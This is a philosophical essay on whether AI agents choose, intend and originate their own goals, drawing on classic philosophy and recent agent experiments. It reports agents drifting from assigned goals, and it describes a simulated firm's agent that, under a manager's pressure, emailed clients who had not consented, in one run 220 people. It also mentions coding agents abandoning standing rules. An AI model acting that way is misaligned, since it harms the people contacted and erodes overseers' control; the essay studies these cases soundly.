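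Menon and colleagues found that copying could also undermine newer models. They let GPT-4o-mini, an older model, run the fund for 30 rounds and drift away from profit, then had another model take over. Some models that had resisted pressure on their own now continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively, a little like Anna, who sincerely believed she would end her love affair but was never going to.

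*Changing goals at the right time.* An agent that only repeats its earlier behavior should do badly when it has to stop. In another experiment, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it should have. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the original goal after only 16 rounds of pursuing the temporary one.

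Menon and colleagues changed the goal itself. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they edited its original instructions to say that it should minimise emissions, without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. An agent that kept pursuing profit might have been committed to the old goal, or might not have noticed the new one. Researchers could ask it to state its current instructions before its next trade. If it correctly named the new goal and still pursued profit, it would be more plausible that it was committed to the old one.

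*Conflicting requests.* *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent at a fictional Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients about their portfolios. A manager kept pressing it to reach more people but never gave it permission to contact anyone in particular. In one condition, the agent's instructions specified existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. After six messages from the manager, it had contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs (the paper's abstract gives 2). When the instructions mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting", it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one of those it reached 220 people.

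When its instructions spelled out the limits, the agent argued with its manager and cited privacy law that nobody had shown it. It seems to have treated the limits as constraints on what else it could do, which is a sign of adoption. But the same model rarely held back when its instructions left out the limits, so having information about the law evidently wasn't enough to make the agent treat the law as a constraint on its plans. We also can't say that the agent with vague instructions abandoned the narrower goal, because nobody had given it that goal. It may have adopted the manager's wish for a larger audience instead.

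Drift can also reveal an agent's other priorities. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve requests in a row. One rule, meant to favour efficiency, was to rely on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments opposing the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run in favour of security. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted very little. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy instead.

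We might expect this asymmetry if GPT-5 mini had something like a policy of giving security extra weight, though it doesn't show that the model had reflected on such a policy. The asymmetry also makes the drift score harder to interpret. Some comments claimed that auditors had found serious problems or that a practice was now forbidden. A sensible employee who read such a comment might also stop following the old rule, or at least ask about it. To distinguish fickleness from reasonable reconsideration, researchers would have to compare how the model responds to comments that give a good reason and to comments that merely insist. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard criterion for when an agent has maintained its goal.

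### Is sampling an output choosing it?

An agent that passed all these tests would still produce its words by sampling, with a program drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this is not choice, because a random draw makes the output less predictable but doesn't make the system its author. On his account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, and this requires intrinsic intentionality. He thinks language models lack both this ability and intrinsic intentionality. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score instead of recognising that one line gives the better reason.

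He is right that randomness isn't choice, but if engineers removed the randomness, we would still have to ask whether the system chooses. We need to know what the random draw determines. Suppose we restart the payroll agent a hundred times from the point where it is about to write its plan. If it sets out to repair the date library in 97 runs, however it words the plan, then something in the model's state before the draw has largely determined what it will do, and the draw usually affects only the wording. If it chooses the repair in 50 runs and a workaround in the other 50, the draw has determined which one it chooses.

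Even then, an intention could begin with the draw. Someone who can't decide between two equally good bookshops may toss a coin, head for the shop it selects and stop thinking about the other. She now intends to go to that shop, even though it was selected at random. Similarly, once the program has drawn "repair the library", the model reads those words at every later step. If the agent then plans around the repair and keeps to it after a minor setback, the draw has started something that works like a commitment. If the agent switches to the workaround as soon as another draw favours it, it has no such commitment. Williams's doubts about commitment in the rhyming experiments are therefore a stronger objection than the use of sampling.

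If choosing requires only a state that settles what an agent does, Keshet's argument from sampling doesn't show that a language model can't choose. He would reply that playing the right functional role isn't enough, because the state must also mean something to the system itself. But this is Searle's objection, and it would apply equally to a program that used no random sampling. Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning scores attempts sampled from the model, so training can favour ways of settling on a plan that lead to success.

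Keshet's example of a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another is stronger evidence, because it suggests that nothing holds the model to what it says. But the example counts mainly against endorsement, since an agent could have no settled view about promises and still be settled on repairing a library this afternoon. His conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which may require much more than intention. A four-year-old who waits for her father to leave the kitchen before climbing up to the biscuit tin intends to take a biscuit, but few people would hold her as responsible as an adult.

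## Whether a machine can be the source of its goals

Nobody asked the four-year-old to take a biscuit, so her goal seems to have started with her, whereas the payroll agent's goal started with a user who wanted the tests to pass. The debate over whether a machine can originate anything began before anyone had built a working computer.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was thinking of mathematical discoveries more than goals, but if a machine does only what people order, its goals must come from those people too.

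Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. Turing said machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. This doesn't do much to show that a machine can originate goals, since a calculator can also surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic. He also doubted that people could be sure their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught.

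Turing proposed building a machine that could learn. In a passage that Berkich quotes, he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Programmers might write a simple "child programme" and then educate it. He admitted that it sounds paradoxical for a machine's rules to change, because they are supposed to determine how it will respond whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay the same while learning changes less fundamental ones, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the training algorithm is like the constitution and the weights are like the laws that change under it.

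By 1960 a few machines could learn. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that played draughts by giving each possible move a score. Such a program might count 10 points for winning a piece and 1 for every move it will have available next turn. A move that wins a piece but leaves it five fewer moves next turn then scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the program tends to make it. If it has usually lost after such exchanges in its recorded games, it may raise the value of an available move to 3. The same exchange now scores 10 − 15 = −5, and the program avoids it.

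After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener, a mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, concluded that the program showed originality even in how it weighted its strategy. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

But his warning was about purposes that people do put in. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned from war games with badly chosen rules could win on points while destroying the country it was defending. In both cases the machine chooses its own means to a goal that people specified carelessly.

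Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

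Samuel held this view for decades. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) discussed an earlier paper in which Wiener himself had said that the danger of machines did not lie in "an independent will". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, even though computers had become far more complex. He called Wiener's later worries about automation almost paranoid.

Samuel's choice between magic and illusion leaves out a third possibility. People might be entirely physical systems and still have wills, just as, for Davidson, a reason can be a cause that also has a physical description. Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about the draughts program than their tone suggests, since neither thought it had chosen to care about winning.

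### Three things "source" can mean

Their dispute is easier to follow if we separate three senses in which a system might originate a goal.

| Sense | A person | The payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| First cause: nothing earlier accounts for the goal | She makes a decision that no earlier event explains | It has a goal that neither its training nor its input explains |
| Own learning: the goal comes from what the system learned by acting | A child who has burned her hand wants to stay away from the stove | It wants to tidy code because its tidier attempts scored better in training |
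| Endorsement: the system has assessed the goal and accepted it | She questions the religion her parents taught her, and keeps it | It considers its preference for tidy code, and would drop it for a good reason |

The claim that "nothing comes out that people haven't put in" is most convincing as a denial that a machine can be the source of its goals in the first sense. The draughts program is evidence about the second sense, although it learned how to win rather than to want to win. Neither Wiener nor Samuel said much about endorsement, which Frankfurt and Korsgaard think can make even an inherited goal one's own.

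### Samuel's argument after training

Samuel could say that the programmer specified the rules his program used to change its weights. Engineers today also specify the training algorithm, the data and the score, so his argument still seems to apply to a language model, though whether it does depends on what he meant by "derived".

The payroll agent repaired the date library as a means to the user's goal, so the purpose of the repair came from that goal. But training can also produce a goal that comes from the engineers' choices only in the sense that those choices caused it. For example, the CoinRun agent's designers wanted it to collect the coin, but it ran to the far right even when the coin was somewhere else, which served no purpose of theirs. This was not the "malfunctioning" that Samuel allowed as an exception, because the training program ran exactly as written.

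Samuel could broaden "put in" to cover everything that causes a machine's behaviour. His slogan would then be true of the CoinRun agent, but by the same standard a child's genes, parents and teachers put in everything that comes out of her. He could also say that the designers were careless to put the coin in the same place every time. That would make them responsible for what the agent did, but it wouldn't mean they intended the agent to run to the wall. Similarly, if I leave the gate open and the dog chases the postman, I may be responsible even though I didn't intend the dog to chase him.

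So training breaks the link Samuel relied on between the designer's intentions and the machine's apparent ones. It doesn't prove that the machine has intentions, since running to the right might just be a habit. *The Emergent Mind*, by the cognitive scientists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, puts the position more carefully. In passages quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), they write that the goals organising an AI system's behaviour belong "largely" to its designers, who choose the training data and rewards.

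They also write that today's systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". People have brain systems that let a goal shape their planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more. Suri thinks engineers could someday build something similar into an AI system, with guardrails. This would help the system *keep* a goal, which matters for commitment. But it wouldn't by itself make the system the source of the goal, just as an accountant doesn't become the source of her manager's instructions by remembering them well.

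### Baker's first-person argument

In "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981), Lynne Rudder Baker gave an argument that would exclude every machine, trained or not. She was concerned with what Berkich calls *original* agency, which a machine would have only if its acts were more than an extension of its designer's. In a slightly shortened form of his reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. An original agent must be able to form intentions.
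2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Having that perspective requires self-consciousness.
4. A machine, being something that people design and program, only applies rules to discrete input, such as strings of digits.
5. Nothing that only applies rules to discrete input is self-conscious.
6. So no machine can be an original agent.

The conclusion follows if the five premises are true. Baker took the second from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus, for example, demands that the city find the killer of Laius without knowing that he is the killer. He could learn the killer's height and route and the date of the crime and still not think "it was me". Someone who can think about himself in this way can also recognise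 his thoughts as his own, which is why Baker connected the first-person perspective with self-consciousness.

Baker supported the fifth premise by arguing that no amount of third-person information compels a shift to first-person knowledge. This seems right as a point about logic, since a complete file on the killer of Laius does not entail the sentence "I killed Laius". But Oedipus does eventually realise the truth, and since logic alone can't have taken him from the file to "I", something about how he works must have done so. Her argument doesn't show that a machine could not work in a similar way. A program running as process 4127 might read "process 4127 is using too much memory" and free some of its own memory. It would have connected a description of itself with what it does, without having to deduce anything containing the word "I".

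Baker could answer that the program isn't *conscious* of being the one at fault. That is very likely true, but the argument would then depend on whether a machine could be conscious, and much less on the special logic of "I". Berkich thinks defenders of machine agency would be rash to argue that a machine could be conscious, because nobody has a good physical explanation of consciousness. He instead attacks the second premise, arguing that Davidson's conditions require a system to represent itself but not to be self-conscious.

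He also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut as notches into a plastic disc. A child programs the car by fitting a different disc, but the car can follow only the routes that the disc's maker cut. Real machines can use sensors, learn from trial and error, and write new programs for themselves, as if the car could cut new notches whenever it hit a chair leg. Engineers can also evolve programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that work best.

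This is a good answer to Samuel, but only a partial one to Baker. A car that cuts its own notches gets information that no programmer gave it, but it may still do so by applying rules to discrete input, which is all she claims in her fourth premise. In Berkich's main example, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground ahead and chose their own routes around obstacles, but mission control told them where to go. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and Samuel would have called the choice of route a subsidiary intention.

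Baker later weakened her requirement. She distinguished the "robust" first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a "rudimentary" one that they share with infants and many animals. A dog that wants a bone goes to where it remembers burying one and digs. It reasons from its own position without a concept of itself. Baker thought this was enough for a minimal kind of agency. She also argued in 2008 that being made for a purpose does not make a thing less real or inferior in kind. Genetically engineered viruses that attack cancer cells are hard to classify as either natural objects or artefacts, and she suspected that the boundary between the two would become fuzzier.

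A coding agent has something like the dog's position. The file name "./dates.py" refers to the file of that name in whatever folder the agent is working in, just as the dog's "over there" depends on where the dog is. But in "When Does a Person Begin?" (2005), Baker said that even the rudimentary perspective requires sentience. On her later view, then, the coding agent's problem is that it probably feels nothing. Its being a machine matters only if machines can't feel. Her early argument bears mainly on endorsement, since someone who reflects on whether to keep a goal has to think of it as her own. It is much less convincing about learning, because the dog learns without having the concept "I".

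### The argument from life

Other sceptics think that only living things can have goals. A November 2026 essay from The Conversation, republished in Information Age, makes the argument briefly. Every mental state is about something, and the essayist treats this as a task: when we see or think, we are trying to pick out part of the world. Only something with goals can perform such a task. AI agents can develop complex and unexpected subgoals, but people set the goals that ultimately drive them, and the essayist considers the subgoals "literally meaningless" apart from those human aims. In the essay's example, a footballer who runs past a defender is trying to score, and without that larger goal the run would be mere activity.

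The essayist then argues that only living things can supply such goals. A living body must constantly rebuild itself to stay alive. Simple signals that regulate food and warmth developed into pleasure and pain, and eventually into symbolic thought. An AI agent's computations have no such connection with the hardware they run on. The essayist allows for a future artificial form of life, but concludes that for now an ant is a better candidate for consciousness than an AI agent.

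A subgoal may well have no point without a larger goal, as the football example suggests, but the larger goal can come from someone else, as the accountant's did. The example also doesn't cover an aim that serves no human purpose, such as renaming functions that no test uses. If an aim has meaning only through what people want, this one has none, yet an engineer may still need to mention it to explain what the agent keeps doing. The essayist is more convincing in saying that people are responsible for what AI agents do, but this doesn't require the agents to lack goals, since a dog has goals and her owner is still responsible for her.

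Enactivist philosophers have developed the connection with life in more detail. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a system that continually produces the parts that produce it, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), uses the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only because there are organisms that need it and can live on it. On this view, the bacterium has a goal, whether or not anyone observes it, because some of its encounters help to keep it alive and others threaten it.

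In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, be able to change how it interacts with them, and regulate these changes according to a norm that comes from its own organisation. A coding agent meets the second condition when it runs a command. The first is harder to meet, because people decide whether the agent is only the weights or also includes the harness and its notes. It's also unclear what norm a coding agent could get from its own organisation, since failing every test would leave its weights unchanged.

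Functionalists can answer that if what matters is that a system maintains itself and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, the system could be made of metal. In 2010 the computer scientist Matthew Egbert, working with Barandiaran and Di Paolo, modelled on a computer a bacterium whose swimming depended on how well its metabolism was going. Such a bacterium could be drawn to a new kind of food without a special detector for it. An enactivist may reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. But a robot that had to find fuel and repair itself would really depend on doing both. The University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026) reports that Egbert has joined a three-year programme on whether artificial systems could have the agency and meaning found in living ones.

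Functionalists can also point out that many human goals have little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker may die pursuing his goal. Enactivists say that such goals grew out of simpler ones that did serve survival. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that every goal must have that history. Paper money grew out of gold and silver, yet the euro has never been redeemable for gold.

Enactivists are best at describing the consequences of failure, such as the death of a bacterium that never finds sugar. But having something to lose isn't the same as having a goal, since a gambler playing with someone else's money can still be trying to win.

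Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, reaches a similar conclusion about present systems but doesn't make being alive a requirement. He thinks AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these come from outside. Living things have purposes of their own, which arise together with their goal-directed behaviour. Only life has them at present, though Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop in the same direction. He adds that a system doesn't acquire purposes of its own merely by pursuing goals that its designers never wanted. If he is right, running to the wall was not the CoinRun agent's own purpose, even though its designers didn't intend it.

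The argument from life doesn't fit any of the three senses neatly. A bacterium inherited its need for sugar, so it isn't the first cause of that need. It also can't reflect on the need, and it didn't have to learn to seek sugar. Enactivists are asking whom a goal matters to, and a goal could matter to a system whatever its source.

### Where human goals come from

The child didn't choose to like biscuits. She likes sugar because liking it helped her ancestors survive, and she knows about the tin because her father keeps biscuits in it. However far back we trace a person's goals, we find causes that the person didn't choose. If a goal with outside causes can't be one's own, then the child's isn't, and probably no human goal is. This is the regress objection to dismissing a machine's goals on the grounds that they came from its training.

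Some philosophers accept the regress and conclude that people are not ultimate sources either. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that to be truly responsible for what we do, we would have to be responsible for how we are, and so for whatever made us that way, without end. If he is right, nobody originates a goal in the first-cause sense, so machines are no worse off than people. Roderick Chisholm, by contrast, argued in 1964 that a person who acts freely is a "prime mover unmoved" who causes something without being caused to do so. That would give people a power that machines may lack, but Chisholm would still have to explain why a brain can have it and a computer can't.

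A sceptic may answer that training is unlike evolution because only training is guided by someone's plans. A case from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) helps to test this objection. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows all the laws of nature, which in this story leave nothing to chance, and she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into a man named Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie thinks carefully, decides what to do and brings about the event, as she planned.

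Mele used the case to question whether people could be free in a world without chance. Even if Ernie isn't free, it would be strange to say that he doesn't *intend* to do what he does. He has reasons, he has settled on a course of action, and he may never have heard of Diana. So it seems that an agent can have intentions even if someone designed it completely and for a purpose.

The regress objection therefore removes one reason for denying that a machine could have its own goals, but it gives no reason to think that any machine has them. A falling stone also has causes that stretch back indefinitely, and it has no goals. We still need a criterion for when a goal is a system's own, and people's goals must be able to meet it.

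### Goals acquired by learning

Fred Dretske thought that learning made the difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished what triggers a piece of behaviour from what set the system up so that the trigger would have that effect. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and turns on the boiler. The cooling is the trigger, but it has this effect because an engineer connected the strip to the boiler, and the engineer did so because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates helps explain the thermostat's behaviour, but only through the engineer's reasons.

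An animal that learns does not need the engineer. In one of Dretske's examples, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. It then avoids butterflies with those markings, including a harmless species. An internal state that indicates the markings now makes the bird turn away, and the state acquired this effect because of what it indicated when the bird got sick. For Dretske, the bird therefore has its own reason for avoiding the butterfly. An insect that avoids something purely by instinct has no such reason, because its ancestors' experience set up the connection between the internal state and the behavior.

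Reinforcement learning seems to do something similar. Suppose a state in the model indicates that a test is failing because of a shared library. In some training attempts this state leads the model to repair the library, those attempts score well, and the algorithm strengthens the connection between the state and the repair. The state acquired this effect because of what it indicated in the model's own attempts, not because an engineer decided that it should lead to repairs. This makes the model a much better candidate than the thermostat for passing Dretske's test, and it is the strongest case for origination in the second sense.

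Goals are harder to fit into Dretske's account than reasons for particular actions. The bird learned to avoid the butterfly because being sick was already bad for it. Dretske explained a basic desire as a state that makes certain results rewarding to an animal, so that a hungry rat learns to do whatever gets it food. In a language model's training, a separate program provides the score, and the algorithm can adjust the network's weights even if the network doesn't want a high score or represent one. So training might give the model its own reason to repair the library, even though the engineers chose which result to reward.

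A dog trainer also chooses what to reward, but he has to use something the dog already likes, while an engineer can reward anything she can measure. This difference may matter less once training is over. If the finished model pursued tidy code by many means, and gave up other things to get it, tidy code would function as a goal for the model even though nothing had been rewarding to it before training.

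### When a change of values leaves them one's own

Learning from one's own experience still isn't enough for endorsement, because people can come to hold values through processes they don't control. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagined two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has thought about how to live and values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly remove the values that compete with Beth's work and give her values like Ann's. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann and approves of her new values when she reflects on them.

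The two women now have the same relevant values and endorse them equally, but only Ann's values seem to be her own. Mele concluded that autonomy depends partly on history. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and change her values, and gave her values that she can't shed. Ann could have used the same capacity to give up her values. If Mele is right, an AI agent's approval of its goals wouldn't settle whether they were its own, even if we could establish that the approval was sincere.

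A model's first training differs from Beth's brainwashing, which bypassed her existing capacity to assess values. A network whose weights are still random has no values and no capacity to assess any, so its first training can't bypass one. First training is closer to the early upbringing of a child, who acquires her first values before she can evaluate them. She can question those values later if her upbringing also gives her the ability to do so.

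Later training is more like Beth's case. Suppose a finished agent could weigh its preferences and revise them for reasons, and engineers then adjusted its weights overnight to make it love tidy code. If its objections could no longer affect that preference, the engineers would have done to it what the dean did to Beth. If it had never been able to weigh and revise its preferences, neither Ann nor Beth would be a good model for it. The ordinary coding agent may never have had this ability, because nothing it concludes about its preferences during a session changes its weights. It can write "stop renaming functions" in its notes, but this is more like a reminder to resist a preference than a change in the preference.

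Beth fails Mele's test of self-government but still intends to write her next book, so an agent could fail the test and still intend everything it does.

Researchers could learn more about the payroll agent's preference for tidy code by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They would give each copy the payroll job with a date library that is ugly but correct, so passing the tests wouldn't require rewriting it. If the copies from before reinforcement learning leave the library alone and the later ones rewrite it, the preference probably arose from the model's own scored attempts. The researchers would then check what the score measured. If it included marks for readable code, the engineers had rewarded tidiness, perhaps without thinking about libraries that other teams use. If it counted only passing tests, tidiness may have started as a way to pass them and persisted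 when it no longer helped. To look for endorsement, the researchers could show the agent the other team's broken report and see whether it then stops rewriting libraries whenever other people depend on the code, or only when someone mentions reports.

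## What AI agents pursue when nobody set the goal

A user who finds the payroll agent tidying files that nobody mentioned might trace the aim to any of several places:

- *A designer's rule.* An engineer set the harness to start maintenance whenever the user is away.
- *The training data.* The model learned from code by programmers who tidy up as they go.
- *The training reward.* Tidier attempts scored better.
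- *The surrounding text.* A comment in one of the files reads "clean this up one day".
- *The agent's own earlier activity.* It wrote "finish tidying" in its notes last week.

These can combine. A comment in a file might set off a habit that the training reward produced.

### Systems built to choose their own goals

Some researchers deliberately build systems that set their own goals, mainly so that they will pick up a wide range of skills, as children do. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such systems "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair,

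g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. If a robot is to move a block, z_g could be the coordinates of a spot on the table, and R_g could return 1 when the block is within two centimetres of that spot and 0 otherwise.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply both the goal and the reward. An autotelic agent looks at its situation, picks a goal, tries to reach it and scores the attempt itself. It stores its attempts and uses them to improve. It can also learn from a failure "in hindsight". If a robot tries to push a block left and knocks it right, it can reuse the attempt as an example of how to move a block right. This is a good way to learn, but it doesn't mean that the robot knocked the block right on purpose.

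The agent also needs a way to decide what to practise next. One rule, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his collaborators helped to develop, is to practise whatever the agent is getting better at fastest. For example, a robot arm with three goals could compare its last 20 attempts at each goal with the 20 before.

| Goal | Earlier 20 attempts | Latest 20 attempts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a stick | 18 successes (90%) | 19 successes (95%) | 5 points |
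| Pick up the stick | 4 successes (20%) | 9 successes (45%) | 25 points |
| Ring a bell beyond its reach | 0 successes (0%) | 0 successes (0%) | 0 points |

The robot chooses to practise picking up the stick, because touching it has become too easy to teach the robot much and ringing the bell is still too hard. The designers also have it choose a goal at random one time in ten, since otherwise it would never try the bell again. Later, it can pick up the stick in 18 attempts out of 20 and has stopped improving. On one of its random tries it hits the bell with the stick, and its success rate with the bell soon rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Its success rate is now changing most for the bell, so it practises ringing it.

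In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Oudeyer (2022) describe how an agent that sets its own goals can move from easier to harder ones, making its own curriculum. They recommend stating the goals in language, because words are abstract and can be recombined. A robot that understands "lift the red block" and "push the blue block" could set itself the goal of lifting the blue block.

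The robot's own earlier activity explains why it turned to the bell when it did. But its designers put the bell on the list, decided what counts as ringing it and made the robot choose goals based on improvement. According to Colas and colleagues, the simplest autotelic agents only select from goals that people have defined in advance, while more advanced ones also learn to represent new goals and measure their own success at them. The more advanced agents have a better claim to originate goals through their own learning. In both kinds, the rule for choosing usually comes from the designers, much as a child's curiosity comes from evolution.

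Colas and colleagues take their idea of a goal from psychologists who define it as a representation of something an organism is "committed" to approach or avoid. Little of this commitment remains in the formal pair. The robot acts on its goal until the attempt ends and then picks again, so it doesn't need to protect the goal from rival plans, which Bratman would expect an agent to do with an intention.

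Whether a system selects its own goals can also depend on what we count as part of the system. In Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, a mechanism sets the balance between two kinds of reward at the start of each round of training, one for exploring and one for doing well at the task. Its developers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, the same program sets its own goals.

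The same question arises for language-model agents with a harness. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gives it a task, but its designers have built in routines for it to inspect the system and improve itself, and have ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The agent picks the particular job, but it looks for one because of the designers' rule. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adapts an instruction-following model to set its own tasks. The paper is suitably cautious, aiming for agents whose behaviour is open-ended enough that they *appear* to choose their own goals.

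### Left alone with a memory and an operator

An ordinary language model has no rule for choosing what to practise, so its behaviour without a task is harder to predict. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and whatever an agent wrote at the end of one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Their only means of acting were storing memories and sending messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations.

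Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on themselves, and philosophising about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find food. It invented an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, worked out when the method would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by thinking through what each step would do, and found four bugs. This looks a lot like pursuing a goal through a series of subgoals. The agent kept to one project for most of the run, and its actions in each cycle made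 sense given the cycle before.

A Gemini agent that was trying to predict its own behaviour forecast that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself. It treated the mismatch as an interesting result and revised its theory of itself, as the detective corrects his list when it doesn't match what the shopper bought. So it seems to have predicted the message without intending to send it.

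All six models received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised. Szeider thinks training is the most plausible explanation, and suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong bias towards completing tasks. His experiment can't separate the effects of the training data from those of the training reward, since both shaped each model.

The agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Szeider used settings that left little randomness in the sampling, which might explain why three runs from the same prompt turned out alike, although Grok's settings allowed no more randomness than any other model's and it still produced all three patterns. And with only three runs per model, a model that tends to choose projects two times in three would choose them in all three runs about 30 per cent of the time.

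The prompt and the operator's answers also influenced the agents' choice of topics. Szeider's prompt described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them that they existed in cycles, which encourages them to reflect on what they are. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said that the experiment was meant to show what *emerges* when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent took up finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal. These exchanges make it hard to say that the topics came from the models alone, though a person's interests often start from a chance remark too.

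### When agents do nothing

No direct replication of Szeider's study seems to have appeared, but later experiments suggest that his agents may have been busy because he told them to be. He wrote in their prompt that they "must proactively choose what to explore". In *Read and Ignore* (2026), researchers gave agents public-service records and left them to direct themselves. The agents read the records in about 97 per cent of these open-ended runs, but produced something or took up a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent, and 80.3 per cent of runs counted as idle. When the researchers assigned an explicit task, agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, although in half of these they hadn't read the records they were supposed to summarise.

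The researchers also tried an instruction that named the material but left the task open, which made little difference. The agent reasoned that it needed an instruction in 32 per cent of these runs. It named at least one "decision lever" in 59 per cent but worked on one in only 3.1 per cent. Noticing that something could be changed is not the same as deciding to change it. The idle agents had not usually decided to leave things alone either, since the agent stated that the files should stay as they were in only 0.8 per cent of open-ended runs.

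The influence of the instructions is especially clear in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together on weekly goals. One week, described in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), the organisers announced that they would not set a goal and encouraged each agent to choose one. The agents' choices included generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched NASA pictures. Two months later, AI Digest worded the invitation as an assignment, telling the agents that "Your new goal for this week" was to choose a goal and pursue it. The agents were in a similar position to an employee whose boss tells her to come up with a project. The project may be entirely her idea, but she wouldn't have been looking for one without the instruction.

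The organisers also told these agents to pick something new instead of continuing with their last goal, evidently expecting that an agent's earlier work might otherwise determine what it did next. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) offers better evidence of this. The researchers put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate but identical simulated islands and left them undirected for 30 hours. Every hour they reset the session and restored the island, but the agent kept its memories, notes and programs. The copies took up different activities. Since the model, prompt and island were the same for every copy, the differences probably began with small random variations in sampling, and they could have persisted from one hour to the next only through the agents' own records.

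An agent's goals can come from its earlier activity, just as a person who picks up a guitar by chance may become a guitarist. That activity explains why one agent has a goal that an identical agent lacks, but not why either agent acts at all. The researchers therefore also ran five agents with a reduced prompt and no SOUL.md file, to see how much the behaviour depended on the disposition people had written for them.

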